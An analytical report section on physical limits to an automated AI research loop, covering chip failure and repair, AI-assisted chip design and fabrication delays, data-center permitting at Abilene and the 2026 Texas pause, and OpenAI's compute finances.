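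Newer hardware may also fail less often. Meta's 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama 3 run, assuming eight chips per server. Lablup's cluster had about 4.9, though that figure is based on only 17 failures in 55 days. The same calculation as before gives a chip and memory fault rate of about 3.2% a year for the 32,000-chip job.

If one failed chip disables its whole server, the 9.1% becomes 73 faults a year for every 100 servers.

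| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 rate, every fault permanent | 91% | 83% | 64% |
| The same, but 22.7% clear on restart | 93% | 87% | 70% |
| The same, but 73% clear on restart | 98% | 95% | 88% |
| Rate of Meta's 32,000-chip job, every fault permanent | 97% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 rate, each fault costs a server of eight chips | 48% | 23% | 3% |

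The last row is probably far too pessimistic, since software could often be adapted to use the seven remaining chips. But it shows that the answer depends as much on how the software handles a damaged server as on how often chips break.

The American supercomputer Titan, which ran for nearly seven years from 2012 to 2019, offers a check over a longer period. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its chips, of which 4,220 (22%) had one of two serious kinds of failure. Both kinds often led to replacement, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). Chips that arrived as replacements had less time to fail. Titan's chips were also much older designs doing different work, but the result is closer to the middle rows of the table than to the last.

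*ReviveMoE* cites worse figures from IBM, where hardware failed at a rate of 2% to 5% a month and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If all the failures had been permanent, only 5% to 30% of the hardware would have been left after five years.

### Technicians and robots

The physical work takes surprisingly few hours. Hardware trouble stopped the Llama 3 run about six times a day. If each stoppage had needed two hours of a technician's time (an invented figure), two technicians a day could have handled them all. With the same repair time, a 100,000-chip cluster that failed every 18 minutes would need about 20 technicians a day.

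Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* reports that Meta's $50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana should have about 1,000 permanent jobs, and that AI data centers typically employ 15 to 300 people. These figures cover all permanent staff, so the number of technicians who repair servers is smaller.

A small job that isn't automated can still delay a repair. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of roughly 2,000 AI chips on which automation cut the average time to return a server to use from 56 hours to 5 within six months, assuming that replacement hardware was immediately available. In practice, the time depended mainly on when an outside firm could service the chips, and automation did not shorten that wait.

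Robots could in principle take over this work, and Meta is testing several. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, two-armed robots have been practising cable work at Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Other machines restart servers, or pull components out and push them back in, which often fixes a bad connection. One worker thought a robot that can swap cables could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles.

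For now the cable robots are slower than people and work under supervision. Meta's inventory robots, which have a much easier job, sometimes have trouble with corners, and their cameras can't distinguish red lights from green ones. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. The head of one robotics company told WIRED that there had been many pilots and demonstrations, "but no provable working solution."

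Robots have improved considerably in demonstrations, though. Microsoft shows a robot removing and replacing every connector on a switch from a GB200 system, the GB300's predecessor. Nvidia and Foxconn, which assembles its servers, have trained robots to build test trays for the GB300. ServerNews' *Машины, которые делают машины* (2026) reports that these robots plug in connectors successfully 90% to 95% of the time and take about 40 seconds per cable. The target is 72 seconds for all four cables. If each cable succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only 81% of the time. These results come from an assembly line, where the tray is new and nothing obstructs the robot. In a working data center, the robot would have to reach past live cables, and a mistake could stop the training run that the repair was meant to protect.

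As of late 2026, people still do nearly all hands-on repairs. Cable swaps and reseating may well be among the first to be automated, because they are frequent and vary little from one to the next. Replacing a circuit board or mending a cooling system is more varied work, and none of these trials shows a robot doing either.

### How long the technicians can be left out

Technicians keep the chips in a training cluster working, though a narrow definition of AI research and development excludes this work. Whether a claim about speed can leave it out depends on how long a period the claim covers.

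Chan and colleagues give an example of a tenfold speed-up after 17 months and about nine doublings of software quality. If chip and memory faults occurred at the Llama 3 rate and were all permanent, the cluster would lose 12% of its chips in that time, or less than a fifth of one doubling of effective compute. Even if each fault took out a whole server, the loss would be about one and a half doublings, which is noticeable but would not stop the loop from accelerating. A few per cent of spare servers and some software for working around dead ones would help the loop more than a robot technician would.

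At the same rate of single-chip failures, 40% of the chips would still work after ten years. That loss alone might not end the loop, especially if the software had become thousands of times as efficient. Failures in other equipment probably would, because thousands of chips share the same power and cooling. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-chip job, but somebody was there to fix it. If nobody repaired a failed cooling system, it could shut down a whole hall of working chips. The 40% figure also assumes a constant failure rate, but chips may fail more often as they age.

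Forecasters can therefore leave repair out of a forecast of fully automated research lasting several months and lose very little accuracy. But if they describe a loop that runs for a decade, they have to include the repairs or state that people will keep making them.

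## Designing and making AI chips

Technicians can keep a cluster's old chips working, but they can't add better ones. AI systems already help design new chips, but a finished design is only a file, and a factory takes months to turn it into hardware.

### From specification to server

Work on a chip starts at a desk, where architects write a specification of what the chip must do. Engineers describe its logic in a hardware language such as Verilog, which looks much like program code, and run simulations to check that the logic meets the specification. Then they lay out the chip, deciding where each circuit goes and how the wires run. At *tape-out* they send the finished layout to the factory, which prints it onto silicon wafers layer by layer. Other plants cut up the wafers, then package and test the chips, and technicians install them in a data center.

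| Stage | Kind of work | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Desk | 4 to 14 months, together with layout |
| Logic design | Desk | 11 to 29 months, together with verification |
| Verification | Desk | Over 6 months for one Intel 486-compatible processor in the 1990s |
| Layout | Desk | Included under specification |
| Tape-out and start of production | Desk, then factory | Weeks |
| Wafer processing | Factory | 3 to 4 months |
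| Packaging and testing | Factory | 1 to 2 months |
| Installation | Data center | Weeks |

The desk figures combine two estimates. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) says a leading-edge chip takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million. It gives this range once for reaching the market and once for reaching tape-out, and the table assumes tape-out. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2023) attributes at least 60% to 80% of design time to writing and verifying the logic. Forethought estimates that a factory can start printing a new design within weeks. The last three rows are rough industry rules of thumb, and the times vary a lot between products.

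Verification takes so long because nobody can patch a finished circuit. A single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, and a serious bug means paying for another. Before Intel released the Pentium 4, its engineers ran a billion tests of 10,000 instructions each.

### AlphaChip and its critics

The best-known use of AI in chip design is for one part of layout, placing the large blocks such as memories. In 2021, Google researchers described in *Nature* a system, later named AlphaChip, that places these blocks one at a time on a grid. Another program then fits the smaller circuits around them. A layout scores higher when its wires are shorter and the chip and its wiring are less crowded, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring placements more likely. The researchers wrote that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers.

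Google has used the layouts in its own AI chips, called TPUs. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 of them in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the later Trillium.

The dispute is about whether older methods do the job better. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaChip with human experts and with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting the ones that make it worse. Both beat AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues replied that the critics hadn't run the published method. They said the critics had skipped pre-training on other chips, used a twentieth as many programs to gather experience, stopped training too early, and tested on outdated chip technology. Goldie and colleagues say pre-training matters a good deal.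 On one open-source processor, a system without it needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained system produced in six.

The current version of the critics' paper addresses most of these objections. It uses Google's own pre-trained model, about ten times as many experience-gathering programs as before, twice the recommended amount of training, and test chips in 7-nanometre technology. Simulated annealing and human experts still beat Google's method with far less computing power.

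The critics now have the stronger public evidence, since they have published their tests, while Google had not fully released its code and data by November 2025. Google's best evidence is a blind internal comparison from 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three, but the software licence forbids publishing the details. *Nature* reviewed the original paper again and upheld it in 2024. AlphaChip may well have been useful to Google's engineers without being the best method available. But if the critics are right, this step hardly needed modern AI, because simulated annealing had already automated it.

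### One system on both sides of the boundary

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improved both software and a chip. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and AlphaEvolve builds on the best versions. Google reports these gains:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power.
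- A kernel, or small program at the core of Gemini's training, runs 23% faster, which shortens training by 1%.
- An arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU no longer carries some unnecessary bits.

The 1% is so much smaller than the 23% because the kernel took up only a small part of the training time. By Amdahl's law, the two figures imply that it was about 5%.

A narrow boundary around AI research includes the kernel and excludes the circuit, even though AlphaEvolve produced both in much the same way. Excluding the circuit is hard to justify in a claim about what AI can do, but it makes sense in a claim about speed. By May 2025, the scheduling rule had been running for more than a year, while the circuit's chip was not yet ready. A year later, in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean described a circuit from the system, perhaps the same one, as part of Google's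 "next-generation TPUs".

By then Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design. AlphaEvolve had also found better rules for what a chip keeps in its fast memory, in two days instead of months of human work. These are Google's own claims, and it doesn't report how much faster the new TPUs are as a result.

### Whole processors in hours

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tried to automate the design of an entire processor's logic. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* describes a program that received only examples of a processor's inputs and correct outputs. For each output bit, the program started with a constant value of 0 or 1. Where the examples didn't match that value, it split the cases by one input bit and repeated the process for each half. It also merged branches that behaved alike, which kept the circuit to a manageable size.

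The program produced the logic for a simple processor in less than five hours. The researchers had the chip manufactured, and it ran the Linux operating system about as fast as an Intel 80486SX from 1991. They estimate that people needed 5,000 hours to design an equivalent processor, and on that basis claim a thousandfold reduction in the design cycle. But that compares a program's running time with hours of human labour, and thirty engineers could work 5,000 hours in about a month. The five hours also cover only the logic, which other design software can turn into a layout.

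This chip became the first processor of a larger project called QiMeng. *QiMeng* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports a second processor that is about 380 times as fast and matches Arm's Cortex-A53, a design from 2012. The project eventually aims to have a specialised language model guide the design of processors and their software, but neither processor was designed with that model, and the project was still in the first of three planned phases. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Unveils World’s First Fully Automated AI Chip Design System* (2025) also relays the concern that AI systems still struggle to balance manufacturing yield, heat and long-term reliability.

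By 2026, general-purpose language models could handle more of the process. The start-up Verkor gave its agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word list of requirements for a processor. The agent wrote a proposal, reviewed it, wrote and tested each part, compared the whole processor with a reference simulator, and produced a layout. After twelve hours it had a design that ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation, below the 1.6 GHz Verkor had asked for. Its benchmark score was about that of a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. No factory has made the chip, and Verkor used an academic model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process rather than a real one.

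The agent sometimes treated Verilog as if its lines ran one after another, like ordinary code. It once concluded that fewer lines would make a faster circuit, but recovered because the design tools measured the actual delays. It also needed very exact instructions. Without a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, it sometimes designed a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues think experienced human architects will remain critical, and expect teams with such agents to reach tape-out in three to six months.

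An updated version designed something closer to an AI chip. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, report that the system took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running language models, starting from a research paper. They loaded the design onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The design would cover 5.7 square millimetres in a commercial 16-nanometre process. Nvidia's H100 is more than 140 times as large and uses a newer process.

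Some research groups supervise their agents more closely. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents turned a simple processor into one that does more work per clock cycle than any published open-source design of its class. Measurements on an FPGA guided the changes because simulating a full test can take hours. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) describes agents that run the whole design process for analog circuits, repeating it tens or hundreds of times, while people set the specification and decide what counts as acceptable.

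Commercial layout is harder. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 layout tasks and found that the models were much better at understanding the concepts than at doing the work with real design tools.

### What Ricursive has promised

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025. At its launch, Ricursive Intelligence (2025) promised to speed up "every stage" of chip design and create a loop in which AI designs chips that train better AI. By early 2026 it had raised $335 million and investors valued it at $4 billion, but CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* reported that the company had no commercial chip and no public benchmarks.

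It isn't clear how much of the design process the company covers. According to etn.se's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*, the company's tools take over once the specification, logic and verification are finished, which would leave out most of the desk time in the table above. LeBigData's *Ricursive lève 335 M$ et atteint 4 milliards de valorisation* instead describes a platform that covers the whole process.

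Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) quotes Goldie in October on what would follow "if" a company could design a chip in a week. She described custom chips for space and augmented reality, but didn't report having designed one that fast. Ricursive has released a language model, Ripple-65B. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* reports that the model scored 80.52 on a test of computer tasks, which is a good result in coding but little evidence of how well it designs chips.

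| Project | What AI did | Evidence | Made in a factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | Placed large blocks | Published tests on both sides, with opposite conclusions | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | Simplified one circuit | Company claim | Yes, according to Google |
| QiMeng, first processor | Designed the logic | Published tests of the finished chip | Yes |
| Design Conductor | Went from requirements to layout | The developer's own tests in simulation and on an FPGA | None reported |
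| Ricursive | Aims to speed up every stage | Company claims | No commercial chip by early 2026 |

### A one-day design

Suppose that an AI system designs an excellent AI chip in one day, the design has no bugs, and a factory has room for it. With the longer times from the first table, the wait looks like this:

| Time after the design is finished | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 month | The factory starts the first wafers |
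| 5 months | The first wafers are finished |
| 7 months | The first chips are packaged and tested |
| 8 months | The first chips are running in a data center |
| 20 months | There are as many new chips as there were old ones |

The last row uses Forethought's estimate that making as many AI chips as already exist would take about 12 months. Forethought based this on how quickly Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled. The first chips from that year of production arrive after eight months and the last after 20. A company could train a new model sooner by giving it a larger share of the early chips.

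Real chips can take longer. In October 2022, Google sent the finished design for its Trillium chip, including AlphaChip's layouts, to be manufactured. It announced the chip 19 months later, in May 2024, though its own staff may have used it earlier.

With ordinary design times, the first chips would arrive 26 to 44 months after work began. Cutting the design time to a day would make the whole process about three to five and a half times as fast. Designing chips even faster would make no noticeable difference, because a factory would still need eight months to deliver the first chip. Someone who counts chip design as AI research, but not manufacturing, could truthfully claim full automation despite that wait.

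While it waited, the company could send off a new design every week. At an invented figure of $20 million per tape-out, this would cost about $1 billion a year, which the largest AI companies could afford. But the company would have sent off about 30 designs before it could test the first finished chip. Testing a design on an FPGA can reveal mistakes in the logic earlier, but not how well a factory will print the layout.

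### The factory

Nearly everyone who needs the most advanced chips depends on the same few companies. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC uses them to make chips for both Nvidia and Google. If TSMC has no spare capacity, an AI company can't easily take its design to another manufacturer.

Building another plant takes years. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020, began construction in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. In 2023 it blamed a delay on a shortage of workers skilled in installing the equipment, a job that AI systems for designing chips would not do.

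Running a plant already takes little manual labour per wafer. Overhead vehicles carry the wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and software decides where each box goes next. People mostly maintain the machines and track down the causes of defects. Replacing these workers with robots wouldn't do much to shorten the three or four months a wafer spends in the plant, because most of that time is spent being processed or waiting for machines. Better scheduling could shorten the waits, and AI might be good at that.

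### Better chips from the same plants

However, a factory can make better-designed chips on the machines it already has, so the company waits months for more computing power instead of the years a new plant would take.

The gain depends on how much better the new design is. LeBigData relays the claim that better-suited chips could give ten times the performance at the same cost. If that were true, and there were eventually as many new chips as old ones, total computing power would be 11 times what it was before. The same number of additional chips of the old design would have doubled it. The tenfold figure is a company's hope, not a measurement. If the new chips were 50% better, the total would be 2.5 times what it was before.

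Forethought's estimate of a hundredfold improvement within current chip technology covers all hardware research, including better lithography machines and manufacturing processes. Better chip design alone, using existing production lines, would presumably achieve less.

These would still be large gains. The stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year, so a tenfold improvement equals about two years of growth and a hundredfold improvement about four. This is a strong reason to include chip design in a forecast covering several years. But each gain from a better design happens only once, and designers will find fewer of them as they approach the limits of the existing machines.

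Infobae also quotes Goldie as expecting demand for computing power to grow at least 10,000-fold within five years. She argues that more efficient chips are the way to avoid building 10,000 times as many data centers. If she is right about demand, even with chips a hundred times as efficient, another hundredfold increase would have to come from better software or making far more chips.

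## Permits, power and signatures at a data-center site in Texas

Finished chips need a building and a great deal of electricity, and a company can get neither without the consent of landowners, officials and suppliers. The Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, was among the first very large AI data centers to break ground in the state, and enough of its paperwork is public to show who had to agree. Lancium, a Houston energy company, owns the land and leases part of it to Crusoe, which develops the buildings and a 360-megawatt gas plant beside them. Oracle is the tenant, and OpenAI pays to use the machines.

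### Who agreed to what at Abilene

The site predates Stargate. In December 2021, Lancium and its customers planned to invest $2.4 billion there over 20 years, according to Area Development's *Lancium Plans Abilene, Texas, Data Center-Bitcoin Campus* (2021). Lancium hoped to break ground in early 2022, but the city still had to annex the land. The Texas Economic Development Council credits the eventual result to four years of work by the Development Corporation of Abilene, which tries to attract employers to the city. Abilene and Taylor County granted their first tax abatements in over a decade.

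| What needed consent | Whose consent | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tax abatements and related agreements | City, county and development corporation | Negotiated from 2021, with amendments announced on June 18, 2024 |
| Lease of the land | Lancium and Crusoe | In force by March 2025, presumably before building began |
| Construction contract | Crusoe and its builders | Presumably before building began in summer 2024 |
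| Grid connection | The grid operator and the local utility | No exact date, but one substation was ready by March 2025 |
| Air permit for ten gas turbines | State environmental regulator | January 22, 2025 |
| Transfer of the air permits to a new owner | Old and new owners, then the regulator | Effective June 24, 2025, with signed forms sent on August 15 |

The companies don't seem to have published the lease or the construction contract. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2024) announced the amended agreements, and its later notice (2025) mentions the lease, a finished 200-megawatt substation and a one-gigawatt substation under construction. The turbine permit's date comes from a draft of the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Federal Operating Permit* for the site. *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, an investigation by the news organisation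 Floodlight, says the developers got their first air permits in 2024. It may give that year because it also counts the permits for backup generators.

Construction began in the summer of 2024, according to Floodlight. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that Oracle told investors on September 10, 2026, that it had received six of the eight buildings. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the last two came online around November 1, so building took about 28 months.

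Slightly more time, about two and a half years, passed between Lancium's announcement and the start of building. The project changed so much in between that not all of this time should count as approval time. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) put the investment in the eight buildings at $47 billion by May 2025, about 20 times the 2021 figure for the whole campus. Once the larger project was agreed, approvals hardly slowed it. Building started within about three months of the amended agreements, and the turbine permit arrived during construction.

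The developers got that permit under rules meant for small polluters. They used a "standard permit" for the ten turbines and a "permit by rule" for 62 backup diesel generators. Neither requires an environmental study, public notice or a comment period. Other gas projects have moved even faster. Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026) reports that one company applied on December 23 to install 206 gas generators at a data center near San Antonio and received its permit 22 days later.

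A quick approval can also mean that few people had a chance to object. Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the Abilene gas plant, told Floodlight that she learned of the data center only after construction had begun. Crusoe has since applied to add 41 turbines, which requires a major permit with environmental reviews and public comment. Bruce Buckheit, a former air-enforcement chief at the federal Environmental Protection Agency, thinks the developers should have put all the turbines in one application. The state regulator replies that it issues only permits that comply with the rules.

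### What software can sign

American law already lets software make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that Texas and nearly every other state have adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. Two companies' electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody at either company has read the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, courts can't deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to whoever the contract would bind.

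The contract binds the person or company using the software. The software isn't a party, so it can't hold a lease or be sued for the rent. The official commentary on the uniform act treats electronic agents as tools, but says artificial intelligence might one day let them act autonomously and leaves it to the courts to take account of that.

An AI system could therefore negotiate and sign a lease for Crusoe in seconds, and Crusoe would owe the rent. But the uniform act applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, so Lancium could insist on an executive's signature in ink.

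These laws also don't let software serve as a council member or an engineer. A Texas city can grant a tax abatement only by a majority vote of its elected council, and it must give 30 days' notice of the meeting. Texas licenses individuals as engineers, and they must seal any building plans they issue. They may seal only work that they did or directly supervised. AI systems could do most of the calculations, but the engineer would still have to supervise them and answer for the result.

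The transfer of Abilene's air permits shows the same limit on a smaller scale. The forms that Meszaros (2025) submitted for the new owner in *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* name a "responsible official". That official, or a delegate, must certify that the information is true "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". The owner's general counsel delegated the task to a director at Crusoe, and both signed the delegation. A program couldn't be the responsible official, though it could make the inquiry and fill in the forms.

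### Law, counterparties and custom

A person may perform a step for three different reasons:

- **The law requires it.** Council votes, engineers' seals and the permit certificate belong here.
- **A counterparty requires it.** A landlord, lender or supplier may refuse to sign with software, even though the contract would be valid.
- **It is customary.** People have always done the work, but nobody insists that they continue.

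When AI becomes capable enough, only the steps required by custom disappear. A legal requirement lasts until somebody changes the law, and a counterparty's requirement lasts until the counterparty drops it. Better AI might persuade them to make those changes, but they would still have to make the decision.

Preparing the transfer forms was mostly customary work. A consultant emailed them to the regulator and mailed paper copies two weeks later. AI could probably do nearly all of this now. The woman in purchasing who orders chips for the imagined laboratory also does customary work, unless the supplier will deal only with a person.

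Some legal rules require a person to do work that a machine might do better. The draft operating permit for Abilene requires anyone checking certain exhaust vents for smoke to stand between 15 feet and a quarter of a mile away, without the sun directly in their eyes. If smoke appears and the owner chooses to test how dense it is, only a certified reader who has completed a course within the previous 180 days may do the test. A camera and an image-recognition program might well give more consistent readings, but the permit would still require a certified reader. The smoke checks and repairs to the machines continue after the site opens.

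It isn't always obvious whether a step needs a person. The law can require an official approval without requiring a person to give it. Texas had already automated some of its environmental permits when the governor told the regulator to stop issuing them.

### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's Public Utility Commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the main Texas grid, to audit all data centers applying to connect to it. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), the audit must be finished before any project moves forward. Applicants must disclose their public subsidies, electricity and water use, owners, and measures to protect neighbours from noise and traffic.

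ERCOT had requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90% of that was for data centers. Much of it will never be built, since developers often apply for several sites at once. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that ERCOT also postponed "Batch Zero", a study of how much power each applicant in the first group could have.

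*Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, by Jacobs, describes two main exceptions to the August order. The order didn't cover places outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso, or projects that supply their own power and need no grid connection. The second exception became much less useful on September 21, when Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to halt permits for data centers as well, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). A developer that avoided the grid by building a gas plant still needed an air permit for the plant.

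The commission's automated electronic filing system still approved some construction permits that the governor wanted stopped. After campaigners noticed, the commission suspended those permits, shut down the system and made applicants submit paper for staff to review, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Within weeks, staff were again doing permit work that the state had handed to software.

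Abbott lost re-election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to stop data-center approvals until the legislature passed new laws. The commission resumed normal permit reviews on November 16, before ERCOT finished its report. The first permit after that apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

By early December, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's survey of more than 250 questions. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present it to the utility commission a week later. Until then, the order keeps new grid connections on hold. Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and has pledged a moratorium of her own.

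### Minutes to sign, months to decide

In June 2026 the council of Bryan, another Texas city, approved a tax abatement for a data-center project worth about $298 million. WTAW's *Bryan City Council Approves A Tax Abatement Agreement With The New Owner* (2026) reports that the four members present heard two opponents, then voted unanimously without discussing it in public. If AI systems had found the site, designed the building and drafted the 27-page agreement, it might seem pedantic to deny that they had done the work because of a signature or a vote lasting a few minutes.

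The people who sign can also refuse, and their decision can take months. The halt on environmental permits lasted eight weeks, and the grid pause will have lasted more than four months if the audit finishes on schedule. Neither had a fixed end date, and National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* points out that the August order never says what a project must do to pass. So an AI system can't simply work out which application will succeed, and a developer could answer every question perfectly and still be turned down.

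Delays like these matter more as everything else gets faster. If a site takes 28 months to build, as Abilene did, a four-month pause beforehand is an eighth of the total time. If AI systems and robots built the same site ten times as fast, the pause would be nearly 60% of the total.

Officials did not cause all of the delay in Texas, and better AI could remove some of it. Before the audit, the utility commission had asked 377 data-center firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. Abbott gave the missing answers as one reason for his order. If paperwork stopped the firms from replying, AI systems could have helped them fill in the forms. But some firms probably chose not to reply. ERCOT later asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, and by December 3 only six had said they were willing. ERCOT thinks worries about revealing exact locations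 may be part of the reason.

Some of those affected can't refuse. Phil Crowley, the head of Taylor County's government, says Texas counties can't impose a moratorium on data centers without the state's permission. Hill County tried to impose one but gave up when a developer threatened a multimillion-dollar lawsuit.

A company that expects to be refused an approval can sometimes plan a project that doesn't need it. Kern describes Chevron's plan to supply Microsoft with 2.67 gigawatts from a gas plant near Pecos that needs no grid connection, so the August pause didn't stop it. Chevron still expected to take until the end of 2026 to decide whether to invest, and the plant isn't due to deliver power until 2028.

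## How OpenAI pays for compute

OpenAI mostly uses computers that other companies own, including those at Abilene, so it has to keep paying for them long after all the permits are granted. The money comes from customers and investors, who pay because they value the models. The models depend on the computers, so the money is part of the feedback loop.

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer describes this loop and supports it with three years of figures. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

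| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, by power capacity | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | About 1.9 GW |
| Annualised revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | Over $20 billion |

Friar takes this to mean that revenue follows available compute, and believes more compute would have brought in customers faster. The figures would look the same if OpenAI had bought more compute because it expected more customers. Both explanations are probably true, with compute and revenue reinforcing each other, but three pairs of numbers are too few to separate the two effects.

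Better models also don't automatically bring in more money. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says that sales surged after OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September. Annualised revenue then stayed flat for two months, largely because customers were lukewarm about the next model, GPT-6.2, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

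### What OpenAI earns, raises and owes

The latest revenue figure OpenAI has confirmed is "close to $50 billion" a year as of the end of September, which Friar gave in a November interview. It combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so it estimates what customers would pay in a year if nothing changed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed source for the revenue OpenAI actually took in from July to September.

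On October 1, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report from unnamed sources that annual recurring revenue was higher, nearing $70 billion. That figure was probably wrong or used a different definition. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter corresponds to $40 billion a year, and a fast-growing company could well end such a quarter at an annual rate of $50 billion, but hardly $70 billion. Reuters also had a source for $50 billion in September, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

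Investors have provided much larger sums at a time:

| Funding round | Amount | Valuation of OpenAI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Announced |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | Announced |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Announced |
| November 2026, unfinished | $11 billion at first, of up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Unnamed sources |

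The first two rows come from TheEnergyMag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026), the third from OpenAI (2026), and the last from Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. OpenAI originally wanted $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By December it was having trouble closing even the smaller round, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.

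How much OpenAI owes for compute is harder to establish. Fortune (2025) put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts, when the company was reportedly making about $13 billion a year. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation gives $856 billion, and the Wall Street Journal now reports around $750 billion in commitments by the end of the decade. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the February and July figures may not cover the same things, since only the later one mentions infrastructure. Some critics also doubt the commitments' reliability because part of the spending isn't binding.

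### Who would pay the $856 billion

The Financial Times saw the July presentation, which OpenAI had prepared for a computing deal. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) gives its main numbers for 2026 to 2030. OpenAI expects revenue to rise from $36 billion to $350 billion a year, for a total of $840 billion. It expects to spend $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* adds $262 billion for everything else. In billions of dollars,

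840 − 856 − 262 = −278.

So OpenAI would need $278 billion from outside, even if everything went to plan. How much the answer depends on growth is easy to work out. The table starts with $36 billion in 2026 and keeps the other costs at $262 billion. (Only the row for OpenAI's forecast uses the company's own revenue total.)

| Revenue growth | Revenue, 2026 to 2030 | Left for compute | Missing from $856 billion |
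|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | $475 billion | $213 billion | $643 billion |
| 77% a year | $760 billion | $498 billion | $358 billion |
| OpenAI's forecast | $840 billion | $578 billion | $278 billion |
| 100% a year | $1,116 billion | $854 billion | $2 billion |

Revenue growth of 77% a year would also lead to $350 billion in 2030, but OpenAI expects to grow faster at first, so its projected total is higher. At 50% a year, revenue would cover only a quarter of the cost of the planned compute.

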